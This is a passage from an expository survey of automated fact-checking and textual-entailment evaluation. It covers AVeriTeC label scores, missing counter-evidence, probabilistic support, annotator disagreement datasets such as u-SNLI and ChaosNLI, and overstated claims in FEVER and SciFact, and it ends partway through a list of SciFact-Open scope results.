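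Accuracy on the verdict alone is easier to compare. A program that always answered "refuted" would score 61% on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists scores of 53.2% for GPT-4o without any evidence and 75.2% for HerO, the best system it lists. A year later, Wang and colleagues measured 77.0% for GPT-5.4 with web search and 75.4% for OpenFC, a much smaller model they trained to search and to decide when to stop.

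Accuracy has barely changed since 2025, and further gains may be hard to interpret because a second group of annotators agreed with the first on only about 71% of claims. The final labels are probably more reliable than that, since they also passed the second annotator's check.

The results for individual labels leave more room for improvement:

| Label | Share of development claims | 2023 baseline, own search | 2023 baseline, annotators' evidence | GPT-5.4 with search, 2026 | OpenFC, 2026 |
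|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 24% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Refuted | 61% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Not enough evidence | 7% | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Conflicting or cherry-picked | 8% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

The last four columns give F1 scores. The 2023 figures are from Schlichtkrull and colleagues, and the 2026 figures are from Wang and colleagues. The two groups tested under different conditions, so only large differences between the years mean much.

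The 2023 baseline did far better on "not enough evidence" when it was given the annotators' evidence than when it retrieved its own. The annotators' evidence probably revealed the label, because it could include questions they had marked as unanswerable. A system that retrieves its own evidence usually finds something related to the claim and has to recognise that it isn't enough.

To identify claims with conflicting evidence, the 2023 baseline labelled each answer separately and combined the labels by the same rule as CLIMATE-FEVER. Even when it was given the annotators' evidence, only 10% of the claims it labelled conflicting had that label in the dataset. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that it often labelled answers as refutations when they only added context.

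The rule magnifies such mistakes. Suppose a model misreads one answer in twenty as taking the opposite side. With three answers per claim, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, so the model would wrongly label about that share of supported and refuted claims as conflicting. That is roughly 12% of all claims, about twice as many as actually have the label.

Weighing the evidence should reduce this problem. In CoVer, a language model gives each piece of evidence a quality score between 0 and 1, the average of four ratings: how directly it addresses the claim, how well the details match, how reliable the source is, and how much factual content it has. The system adds up the scores for and against the claim, so one refuting source with a score of 0.95 outweighs three supporting ones with 0.3 each. With the same evidence, a simple vote would favour the claim, and under CLIMATE-FEVER's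 rule it would be disputed.

However, CoVer has only the labels "supported" and "refuted", so it doesn't address when a conflict should remain open. Ties count as refuted, as do claims whose best evidence is insufficient. Zhang and colleagues tested CoVer on posts from the social network X on which users had written opposing notes. It was right 86.0% of the time, but 81% of the posts in the full collection are labelled "refuted". Its average accuracy over the two labels was 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

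Wang and colleagues kept a separate label for conflict but defined it more narrowly than AVeriTeC does. They require credible evidence on both sides and no good way to decide between them. The claim that Alice has never lost an election is supported under that definition, while AVeriTeC's guidelines classify it as cherry-picking. This may be one reason OpenFC found only 10 of the 38 conflicting claims.

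A similar mismatch affects CLIMATE-FEVER. OpenFC's accuracy on this dataset was 47%, compared with 43% for always answering "supported", and it correctly identified only 6% of the NEI claims. But NEI here means that five statements from Wikipedia don't settle the claim, and OpenFC searched the web, where it may have found evidence that does. Wang and colleagues left out the NEI claims of SciFact, the dataset of scientific claims, for this reason, which would also apply to CLIMATE-FEVER.

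### False claims that nobody has contradicted

All of these rules for refuting a claim depend on what a search can find. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) argues that for most real misinformation, there is no suitable counter-evidence to find. Its main example is a false claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Before fact-checkers investigated the claim, no one had any reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks.

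Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding out why people believed it. It rested on the false assumption that the vaccines contain squalene, a substance that companies harvest from sharks. A document about vaccine ingredients doesn't contradict the claim by itself, since it doesn't mention sharks. It helps refute the claim only once someone knows that the claim depends on squalene. Glockner and colleagues call this knowledge a "source guarantee" that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's reason for making the claim.

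They examined how the fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 claims. After they had set aside 25 that a text-based system couldn't check, such as those about manipulated images, 75 remained:

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's reason didn't support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicted the claim itself | 20 |
| Traced it to a source that wasn't credible, such as satire | 14 |
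| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on expert statements | 1 |

Systems like those built for FEVER look for evidence that contradicts the claim itself, which was available for only 27% of these claims. The claimant's reason or source was essential for 65%. A system given only a claim's text can't easily identify that reason. For example, a document about squalene looks relevant only to someone who already suspects the claim is based on a mistake about squalene.

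Glockner and colleagues also argue that datasets of real claims hide this problem, because their evidence often comes from people who already knew the verdict. In MultiFC, a large dataset that pairs claims from fact-checking sites with search results, their automatic check found that 70% of the 16,244 false or misleading claims had a result that came from a fact-checking article or discussed whether the claim was true. They read the results for 100 of the other claims and found such results for 32. Only 15 had independent evidence against the claim, while 40 had evidence for it, most of it misinformation too. A vote among search results would therefore often support a false claim.

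The leaks also affected models. Glockner and colleagues trained a model to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the search results without the claim. It was right for 59% of the claims with leaked evidence and 23% of the others.

The sample of 75 claims is small and comes from two American organisations, whose choice of claims may not be typical. Some claims could also have been refuted in more than one way. The categories show what fact-checkers mainly relied on, so contradicting evidence may have existed for more than 20 of the 75.

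AVeriTeC partly responded to this argument. Its search tool was meant to exclude pages published after the claim, but about 6% of the answers in the development set still come from fact-checking sites. The second annotator's verdict tested whether the evidence was sufficient. Schlichtkrull and colleagues don't provide a source guarantee, but they record who made each claim and argue that questions and answers can recover that person's reasons.

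This reply is only partly convincing. AVeriTeC's annotators had read the fact-checkers' articles, so they knew which reasons to ask about, while a system has to work them out. Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked whether a web search returned useful evidence for 20 development claims. Searches with the claim and the system's own questions found it for 9 claims, and searches with the annotators' questions found it for 16. The evidence was often available, but finding it required an idea of what was wrong with the claim.

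AVeriTeC's treatment of missing evidence offers another reply. Glockner and colleagues themselves point out that if a vaccine really required half a million sharks, journalists would probably have reported it. An annotator could then refute the claim from the lack of reports, as with the claim about Shakira, without knowing anything about squalene. Fact-checkers relied mainly on this kind of argument for only 5 of the 75 claims. They may prefer to explain where a claim came from, which is more useful to readers, but a system that only has to output a label doesn't need to do this. The argument is weakest for new or obscure claims, because reliable sources may not have reported on them yet.

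OpenFC's results suggest that systems can refute many claims without leaked verdicts. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites and any page dated after the claim, and OpenFC still correctly refuted 272 of the 305 refuted claims in AVeriTeC's development set. But the claims date from 2020 or earlier, so the underlying language model may have learned about some of them in training. OpenFC also refuted about a third of the 195 claims with other labels, so it may have gotten some verdicts right only because it tends to refute claims it can't confirm.

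## Degrees of support and disagreement between annotators

When reliable sources don't mention a dramatic claim, the claim becomes less likely to be true, but none of the usual labels shows by how much. "Support" can also mean either that a claim is probably true given the evidence or that the evidence makes the claim more probable than it was before, and the labels don't distinguish between these meanings. Evidence often supports a claim in both senses, but it can do so in only one.

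### High probability and rising probability

The phrase "most likely true" in the RTE definition refers to how probable a hypothesis is once someone has read the text. The guidelines for the second RTE challenge, reproduced in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, use the same standard. One pair counts as entailment even though another reading of the text would defeat the hypothesis, because that reading is very unlikely and the entailment therefore "holds with high probability". Neither the definition nor the guidelines address how probable the hypothesis was before the text was read.

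In confirmation theory, the study of how evidence bears on theories, evidence can confirm a claim in two senses. In the first, the claim's probability given the evidence must be above one half, or above some higher threshold. Rudolf Carnap called this probability "firmness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013). In the second sense, called relevance, evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability. Carnap thought that the philosopher Carl Hempel had confused the two senses, but the philosopher of science Salmon notes that the first edition of Carnap's own book on probability was also unclear about the distinction.

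One common measure of the change is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence *e* would be if the claim *h* were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*)

The ratio is convenient because it acts directly on the odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

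A ratio above 1 favours the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Suppose 1% of people have a certain disease. A test is positive for 84% of those who have it and for 2% of those who don't. The evidence is that Anna tested positive, and the claim is that she has the disease. Out of 10,000 people, 84 have the disease and test positive, while 198 test positive without having it. The test result therefore raises the probability from 1% to about 30%, or 84 out of 282. The likelihood ratio is 0.84 / 0.02 = 42, so this is strong evidence. But Anna probably doesn't have the disease, and an annotator who did the calculation would have to choose "neutral".

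Now suppose the evidence is that Tom's tracking page hasn't changed for two days, and the claim is that his parcel will arrive. The courier delivers 98% of its parcels. The tracking page stops changing for two days for 20% of the parcels that arrive and 86% of those that get lost. Out of 10,000 parcels, 1,960 show this gap and arrive, while 172 show it and get lost, so the evidence lowers the probability that Tom's parcel will arrive from 98% to 92%. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.86, or about 0.23, which counts against the claim. The claim is still "most likely true", but an annotator might well hesitate to call it entailed because the evidence makes it less likely, and a definition based on "most likely true" doesn't take that change into account.

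The statistician I. J. Good would have shared the annotator's doubts. He objected to calling a claim confirmed when its probability is close to 1 but lower than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to measure the change, including the likelihood ratio and the simple difference between the two probabilities. They don't always agree about which evidence is stronger:

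| Change in probability | Final probability | Difference | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 30% | 30% | +29 points | 42 |
| 50% to 80% | 80% | +30 points | 4 |
| 98% to 92% | 92% | −6 points | 0.23 |

The bottom row has the highest final probability, the middle row has the largest difference and the top row has the highest likelihood ratio. Some philosophers argue that one measure of change is the right one, and others think the measures capture complementary kinds of support. Anyone who wants annotators to record a "degree of support" has to decide which of these numbers the annotators should estimate.

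### A definition based on change

Dagan, who helped write the RTE definition, was also a co-author of a definition based on the change in probability. Glickman and Dagan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*, proposed that a text *t* probabilistically entails a hypothesis *h* if

P(*h* | *t*) > P(*h*)

In Glickman and Dagan's example, "John was born in France" makes it much more likely, but not certain, that John speaks French. By the same definition, Anna's positive test entails that she has the disease. Glickman and Dagan recognized that users would seldom be satisfied with a probability as low as 30%, and added that applications such as question answering would typically also need P(*h* | *t*) to be high. They left texts that lower a hypothesis's probability to later work, so their definition doesn't distinguish Tom's tracking page from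 an irrelevant text.

The probabilities in this definition depend on someone having written the text, not just on whether it is true. Most people whose fathers were born in Italy were born there too, but writers often mention that a man's father was born in Italy because the man was born elsewhere. Glickman and Dagan therefore didn't think that "His father was born in Italy" probabilistically entails "He was born in Italy", and the results of a web search seemed to support this. FEVEROUS's annotators used similar reasoning when they considered what an article about Shakira would have mentioned.

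Under this definition, a text can easily count as entailing a hypothesis just because it is on the same subject. In an early test, *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment* (Glickman, Dagan and Koppel, 2005) paired 50 short hypotheses with 20 news paragraphs each. A program estimated probabilities from the words that tend to occur together in news stories, and reported entailment whenever a paragraph raised the probability of the hypothesis. One paragraph mentioned that the US Federal Reserve was keeping interest rates unchanged, and the program labelled it as entailing that the Federal Reserve had raised them. A story about the Federal Reserve and interest rates does make a rise more likely than an average news story does, but not once the word "unchanged" is taken into account.

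The human judges in this test applied a different standard from the program's. Glickman and colleagues told them to accept a pair if they could infer "with high confidence" that the hypothesis was true. The judges accepted 48% of the pairs, and the program agreed with them on 70%. So even here, the gold labels recorded whether the hypothesis was highly probable given the text, not whether the text made it more probable. Other thresholds would hardly have improved the program's accuracy, but this may be due more to its crude estimates, which considered only individual words, than to the merits of the definition.

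### Asking people for a probability

*Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) was the first large attempt to replace the three labels with probabilities. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how likely hypotheses from SNLI were to be true given their premises. They saw five pairs at a time, each with a slider, and adjusted their five answers relative to one another. The slider had 10,000 steps, with finer gradations near 0% and 100%, because people are more sensitive to the difference between 0% and 1% than to the difference between 50% and 51%. Two or three workers rated each pair, and the average became its gold value. The dataset, u-SNLI, has 61,597 pairs, about 12% of SNLI.

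In the training data, the average rating was 0.93 for entailment, 0.43 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. The order is as expected, but the neutral pairs cover nearly the whole scale. SNLI labels all five of these hypotheses neutral for the premise "A man is singing into a microphone":

| Hypothesis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A man performs a song | 95% |
| A man is performing on stage | 84% |
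| A male performer is singing a special and meaningful song | 15% |
| A man performing in a bar | 14% |
| A man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium | 0.6% |

The top hypothesis is more probable than the average entailment, and the bottom one is less probable than the average contradiction. Some pairs labeled entailment or contradiction also have unusual ratings. Given "A boy hits a ball, with a bat", the workers put the probability of "The kid is playing in a baseball game" at only 78%, although the pair is labeled an entailment. In a pair labeled a contradiction, one wrestler cries and another celebrates, and the workers gave a 50% probability to the hypothesis that the celebrating wrestler is undefeated.

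The ratings contain information that SNLI's labels lack. Chen and colleagues trained one model on the 55,517 rated training pairs and another on roughly 500,000 SNLI pairs, replacing each label with the average rating for that label. The first model's predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the gold values in the test set, compared with 0.50 for the second model and 0.66 for a model trained on both sets.

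However, these ratings are of the final probability. The workers never estimated how likely a hypothesis was before they saw the premise, so the data can't show how much the premise changed its probability. Few men singing into microphones are performing the national anthem at a stadium, but the share is surely higher than among men in general, so by Glickman and Dagan's definition the premise supports even the hypothesis rated at 0.6%.

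The predictions of a model given only the hypotheses still had a correlation of 0.41 with the ratings. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a bias in how SNLI's workers wrote the hypotheses. That bias probably explains most of the correlation, but we should expect some with any rating of final probability, since an elaborate or unusual hypothesis is unlikely under almost every premise.

The ratings are also rough. When Chen and colleagues had three other workers rate each development pair again, the new averages correlated at 0.70 with the old ones. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical gap of about 28 percentage points. A gold value of 60% in u-SNLI is therefore compatible with a wide range of opinions, although averages over many pairs are much more reliable.

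### Models that estimate probabilities

Later models predict these ratings better than a fresh group of workers did. In *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), including two members of the u-SNLI team, trained language models to estimate the probability of any statement given a text. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and trained the models to assign a probability to each one. The estimate is the average of the intervals' values, weighted by these probabilities, so it can fall anywhere on the scale. Language models that state a probability directly tend to repeat a few round numbers, such as 10% or 75%.

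Wang and colleagues first trained on u-SNLI, then added two sources of data. For the first, four language models estimated probabilities for pairs from two other inference datasets and gave their reasoning. Where the estimates differed widely, another model graded the reasoning, and estimates with better reasoning counted for more. The second source was a set of comparisons that specify which of two probabilities should be higher without giving either value.

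Some of these comparisons come from defeasible inference, a task that tests the change in probability directly. Each example has a premise, a hypothesis and an additional sentence that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. A model succeeds if its estimates move in the right direction, whatever their level. The table compares results on the two tasks:

| Model | Rank correlation with u-SNLI ratings | Correct direction of change |
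|---|---|---|
| Older, smaller model trained on u-SNLI | 0.71 | 77.9% |
| Two general language models, without extra training | 0.63 and 0.70 | 77.2% and 75.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' largest model, trained on u-SNLI | 0.81 | 85.1% |
| The same model with the added estimates | 0.81 | 86.0% |
| The same model with the comparisons as well | 0.81 | 88.9% |

The workers' own rank correlation was 0.73. A model trained on tens of thousands of ratings learns what the average worker tends to say, whereas the human figure comes from three people who may each use the slider differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the models judge probabilities better than people. The general language models in the comparison, including GPT-4o, are now old.

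The last two rows of the table suggest that judging the two kinds of support takes partly separate skills. Adding the comparisons improved the model's accuracy on the direction of change by almost three points, but didn't improve its correlation with the u-SNLI ratings. A verifier's estimates of how probable claims are could therefore match people's well, while the verifier still misjudges whether a piece of evidence counts for or against a claim.

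### Disagreement that more annotators don't remove

Averaging ratings makes sense if the annotators are all estimating the same thing and differ only by chance. An average of 50% could come from two people who both think a hypothesis is as likely as not, or from one who is sure it is true and another who is sure it is false.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested how often annotators divide into groups. They took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If people differed only by chance, their ratings should form a single bell curve around the right answer. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single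 curve and a mixture of curves to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back.

A single bell curve was enough to fit the ratings for most pairs. For 20% of them, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, and the mixtures generally predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as a single curve did. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully, and in another, about whether someone who confesses to something must have done it. Some of the second curves may not represent a second opinion, because ratings pile up at the ends of a slider and a lopsided pile can be hard to fit with one curve, though the disagreement about "swat" is hard to explain that way.

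*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) kept the three labels and collected 100 judgments per pair. Its dataset, ChaosNLI, covers 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI where only three of the five original labels matched. It also includes 1,532 examples from a related task, for a total of 464,500 judgments. To keep out careless workers, Nie and colleagues tested them on pairs with near-unanimous labels, and about 40% failed the entry test.

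The new majority differed from the gold label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. These pairs alone make up 4% and 5% of the full development sets, and other gold labels may also be wrong. In one of the SNLI pairs where the majority changed, the premise describes a woman "wearing headphones" and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The gold label was entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. One of the five original votes came from the writer of the hypothesis, who had presumably meant it as an entailment, so only two of the other four people had to choose entailment for it to become the gold label. If 7% of people would choose entailment, the chance that at least two of four do so is about 3%, which is enough to produce quite a few wrong labels in a set of 10,000 pairs.

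For other pairs, more votes didn't produce a clear majority. One premise describes a person "gliding with a huge parachute", and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral, and it isn't clear what the correct answer would be for a pair like this. The best models of 2020 were nearly perfect on the pairs with high agreement and barely better than guessing on those with the lowest agreement.

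### Missing information and mistakes

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether annotators disagree because a single sentence gives too little context. They showed annotators two related words, then two sentences containing them, and then a whole paragraph with the second sentence. Disagreement increased with context, from an average variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, most people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but when a paragraph described boating on a particular canal, one group moved towards contradiction and a smaller one stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that part of the increase may be due to inattention, because longer texts are more tiring to judge.

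*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes a similar test with pictures. Annotators judged 225 SNLI pairs, all originally labeled neutral, first with the caption as the premise and later with the photograph it described. The same five people judged both versions of a pair, giving a label, an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6 each time, for a total of 2,250 annotations.

With the photographs, disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85, and for another 22 the amount stayed the same but the mix of labels changed. Together these make up 75.6% of the pairs. Average disagreement rose slightly, but the increase could easily be due to chance. The researchers chose neutral pairs because photographs were likely to change their labels, so most pairs in SNLI would probably change less. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that disagreement mainly reflects missing information,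 since a photograph shows far more of a scene than its caption does.

Some disagreement is error. To separate errors from legitimate differences in judgment, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 of the MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and explain each label in a sentence. The annotators could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgments. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error if everyone who gave it for that pair later rejected their own explanation.

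By this test, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one wrong label. Agreement, measured by a statistic related to kappa that allows several labels per pair, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers removed the explanations that their own writers had rejected. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only the explanations that most of the other annotators accepted. Some increase was inevitable, because people are most likely to reject unusual labels. Even after this filtering, the pairs had an average of 1.28 labels each, so some disagreement remained.

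The line between an error and a defensible opinion isn't always clear. In one example, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction but later rejected the explanation for that label, so the label counted as an error, even though two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation. Annotators may also have abandoned a reasonable label because they had just read a more persuasive explanation for another one.

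*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to separate two further sources of disagreement: the difficulty of a pair and stable differences between annotators. This is possible because the same four people judged every pair twice. If one annotator always requires stronger evidence than the others, the resulting disagreements mostly reflect that annotator's standard rather than the particular pair.

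### Why a 60/40 split isn't a 60% probability

It is tempting to treat the share of annotators who choose entailment as the probability that the hypothesis is true. But each annotator compares a personal estimate of the probability with a personal standard for entailment. If annotator *i* gives the hypothesis a probability of *pᵢ* and requires at least *tᵢ*, then among *n* annotators:

share choosing entailment = (number of annotators with *pᵢ* ≥ *tᵢ*) / *n*

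The same share can result from very different opinions, as three invented groups of ten annotators show:

| What the annotators think | Votes for entailment | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten think the hypothesis is 60% likely and require 90% | 0 of 10 | 60% |
| All ten think it is 90% likely; six require 85% and four require 95% | 6 of 10 | 90% |
| Six are certain of it and four think it is 10% likely; all require 90% | 6 of 10 | 64% |

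Everyone in the first group agrees that the probability is 60% and votes neutral. The second group agrees about the hypothesis but not about what "entailment" means. Only the third group disagrees about the hypothesis, perhaps because its members read the premise differently. The votes alone can't distinguish the second group from the third.

The confidence scores from *In the Eye of the Beholder* suggest that annotators can disagree without all being unsure. When they split three to two over a caption, their average confidence was still 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous. However, these scores measure confidence in the label, not in the truth of the hypothesis. An annotator can be very confident that a hypothesis is neutral precisely because it could easily be true or false.

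A vote share would differ from a probability even if it perfectly measured how likely each reading of the evidence was to be right. Bjorndahl (2025) gives an example in *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*. A friend has tossed a fair coin out of your sight and will tell you how it landed. You think there is a 60% chance that the friend will report accurately, a 20% chance that they will say "heads" regardless, and a 20% chance that they will say "tails" regardless.

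The friend says "heads". There are three ways this could have happened:

- The friend is accurate and the coin landed heads, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
- The friend always says "heads" and the coin landed heads, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- The friend always says "heads" and the coin landed tails, with a probability of 0.1.

These add up to 0.5, so the probability that the coin landed heads is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. The probability that the friend's report establishes this is only 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%, because an unreliable friend can be right by luck. Bjorndahl proves that the second probability never exceeds the first.

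The same reasoning applies to a sentence with two readings. Let *s* be the probability that the right reading entails the hypothesis, and *q* the probability that the hypothesis is true if the other reading is right. Then:

P(hypothesis) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

For the parachute pair, suppose the 50/50 vote means *s* = 0.5. Someone gliding with a parachute will probably land safely whether or not the premise is meant to convey it, so *q* might be 0.8. The hypothesis would then be 90% likely. The vote share equals the probability only if *q* is 0, meaning the hypothesis is false on the other reading. That may be roughly true when annotators split 60/40 between entailment and contradiction, but not when they split 60/40 between entailment and neutral.

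An inference model typically assigns a probability to each label, which is a third number that people can confuse with these. "60% entailment" reflects the model's confidence that the gold label is entailment. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the probabilities from a 2019 model poorly matched the spread of human opinion. In the 2026 study, most of the 13 models tended to be only slightly less certain on pairs where people disagreed. The median correlation between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement or lack of confidence was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photographs.

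Models that spread their estimates over a whole scale may do better. Wang and colleagues report that theirs often produces two peaks where people are divided, even though they didn't train it on such divisions. In one example, the premise mentions Babe Ruth's 1927 record of 60 home runs in a season, and the hypothesis is that Ruth hit 60 in his lifetime. The hypothesis is certainly true if "60" means at least 60 and almost certainly false if it means exactly 60, so a single estimate of 50% wouldn't fit either reading.

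### The case for three labels

There are still good reasons to keep the labels, most obviously cost. A typical worker for ChaosNLI took about 10 seconds to label an SNLI pair and earned at most 5 cents. At that rate, 100 labels for every pair in SNLI would cost up to $2.9 million. The four annotators for VariErr NLI spent about 41 hours each on 500 pairs, or about 20 minutes of combined work per pair. A slider is cheaper than either method if only two or three people rate each pair, but the averages are then as rough as those in u-SNLI.

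Annotators also agree more easily on a label than on a number. Someone who thinks a hypothesis is 92% likely and someone who thinks it is 97% likely will often both choose entailment, which hides a difference that usually has no practical importance. But labels exaggerate the same difference when one person's estimate meets their standard for entailment and the other's does not.

Estimating a change in probability would be even harder. For the FEVER claim that Harold Ramis was a veteran, an annotator would have to guess how often Wikipedia introductions mention a veteran's military service. Without making that guess, most people can still see that the introduction to Ramis's article doesn't settle the claim.

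Finally, people often have to act on a verdict. An editor prints a statement or cuts it, and a program that checks a summary keeps a sentence or flags it. To act on a probability of 87%, they need a threshold, and the right threshold depends on the situation. An editor should want more certainty before accusing someone of a crime than before giving the name of a stadium. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore argue that systems should report their uncertainty and leave the decision to whoever uses the result.

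This is a better argument for keeping detailed data than for abandoning labels. Anyone can convert a probability into a label by applying a threshold, but the conversion can't be reversed. Datasets can include the individual votes at no extra cost, as SNLI did for the pairs that several people checked.

After choosing a label, annotators could also say whether the text makes the hypothesis more likely, less likely or neither, which would record some of what the labels miss about evidence. They wouldn't need to give numbers, and the results on defeasible inference suggest that models can learn from such answers. Anna's positive test would then be labelled neutral but marked as making it more likely that she is ill. Tom would learn that his parcel will probably arrive, even though the tracking page makes this less likely.

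## Claims that say more than their evidence

An annotator may choose "neutral" because the evidence is weak or because the claim is too strong. Degree of support is how probable the evidence makes the claim. Claim strength is how much the claim asserts: how certain it is, how many cases it covers, what quantities it gives, and whether it says one thing causes another. A reader can judge claim strength from the claim alone but also needs the evidence to judge the degree of support.

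### One trial report and five claims

Suppose a report describes a trial in which 200 adults with migraine chose whether to take a new drug. Over 12 weeks, those who took it had on average 30% fewer attacks than those who didn't. The drug might explain the difference, but the two groups may have differed from the start because the patients chose for themselves. Perhaps people with milder migraines were more willing to try the drug.

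On a fairly strict reading, five claims about the drug would get these labels:

| Claim | What it adds to the claim above | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the drug was associated with fewer migraine attacks | | Entailment or supported |
| The drug may reduce migraine attacks | A possible cause | Entailment or supported |
| The drug reduces migraine attacks | Certainty about the cause | Neutral or NEI |
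| The drug reduces migraine attacks in all patients | Every patient | Neutral or NEI |
| The drug costs more than aspirin | A subject the report never mentions | Neutral or NEI |

The last three claims share a label, but an editor would treat them differently. Changing "reduces" to "may reduce" would make the third claim accurate. The fourth needs the same change, and the editor would also have to delete "in all patients". Softening or narrowing the claim about the price wouldn't help, because the report doesn't mention the price.

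Probability ratings would separate some of these claims but wouldn't identify the overstated ones. If the drug reduces attacks in all patients, then it reduces attacks, so the stronger claim can't be more probable than the weaker one, and ratings should fall as claims get stronger. But a reader might think it 70% likely that the drug reduces attacks and also 70% likely that a new drug costs more than aspirin, although the trial is evidence for only the first.

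Overstated quantities are easier to detect. "Patients who took the drug had 60% fewer attacks" conflicts with the report's figure of 30%, so an annotator would choose contradiction. A mention in the report of one patient whom the drug didn't help would likewise contradict the claim about all patients. Claims that overstate certainty or causation seldom conflict with anything in the evidence, so annotators usually label them neutral.

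### How FEVER avoided hedged claims

In their guidelines for FEVER, Thorne and colleagues told claim writers to avoid "speculative/cautious/vague language", such as "may be", "might be" and "it is reported that". This excluded claims like "The drug may reduce migraine attacks". The rule makes sense for a dataset that needs refuted claims, because hedged claims are hard to refute. To refute "Obama might have visited France", an annotator would need evidence that he couldn't have.

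FEVER's rule against hedged claims still allowed "The drug reduces migraine attacks". If writers followed the rule, no two claims in FEVER differ only in a hedge, so training on the dataset does little to teach a model that "may" changes how much evidence a claim needs. FEVEROUS has a similar gap in its evidence, where it banned hedging.

FEVER's claims could still be too specific. If Wikipedia had confirmed only that Obama toured the UK, the altered claim about a state visit to London would have been NEI. Thorne and colleagues expected such cases and described NEI claims as ones that Wikipedia can't settle because they are "too general, or too specific". But annotators didn't record which reason applied, so readers can't tell from the data which NEI claims were close to being supported.

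### Scientific claims in SciFact

Scientific papers often contain hedges, so a dataset of scientific claims can't avoid the problem so easily. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, which has 1,409 biomedical claims and 5,183 research abstracts. The claim writers, mostly life science students, took sentences that cited another paper and rewrote each as up to three short claims, without seeing the cited paper's abstract. An expert then reversed some of the claims to create refuted ones, for example by changing "protects against severe anemia" to "raises vulnerability to severe anemia".

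Other annotators compared each claim with the cited abstract. They labelled 556 claims supported, 337 refuted and 516 "no info", which is SciFact's term for NEI. On 232 pairs that a second person labelled independently, kappa was 0.75.

This design could have captured a good deal of overstatement, because researchers sometimes cite a paper for more than it found. But annotators had only the usual three labels, and could accept evidence if an expert might reasonably judge that it implied the claim. One claim is that weight-loss surgery "improves resolution of diabetes". The abstract reports "strong associations" between the two, with a hazard ratio of 9.29, meaning that at any given time diabetes was about nine times as likely to resolve in patients who had surgery. The gold label is "supported", on the grounds that a ratio reliably above 1 indicates improvement.

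That reasoning goes from "was associated with" to "improves", as the overstated claim about the migraine drug does. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large ratio, but patients who have surgery may differ from those who don't. Unless the rest of the abstract describes a randomised trial, the claim is stronger than its evidence, and the overstatement is hidden under the label "supported" rather than NEI. The 2020 baseline model got this pair wrong. A more cautious model that answered "no info" because the evidence is only an association would also be marked wrong.

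The model made a similar leap when Wadden and colleagues ran it on 36 claims about COVID-19 written by a medical student. One claim was that the coronavirus "cannot thrive in warmer climates". An abstract reported that most outbreaks had clustered in relatively cool and dry areas, and the model counted this as support. It also found an abstract that refuted the claim.

### When the evidence covers only some cases

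A larger version of SciFact measured how often claims and evidence differ in scope. Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022), in *SciFact-Open*, checked 279 of the claims against 500,000 abstracts. Four models proposed the abstracts most likely to contain evidence, and annotators with biology degrees labelled them. For 206 pairs, the annotators also compared the scope of the claim with that of the evidence:

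- 115 pairs matched.
- In 53, the evidence was narrower than the claim.
- In 18, the evidence was broader than the claim.
- In 20, the evidence was about something closely related, such as a different cancer.

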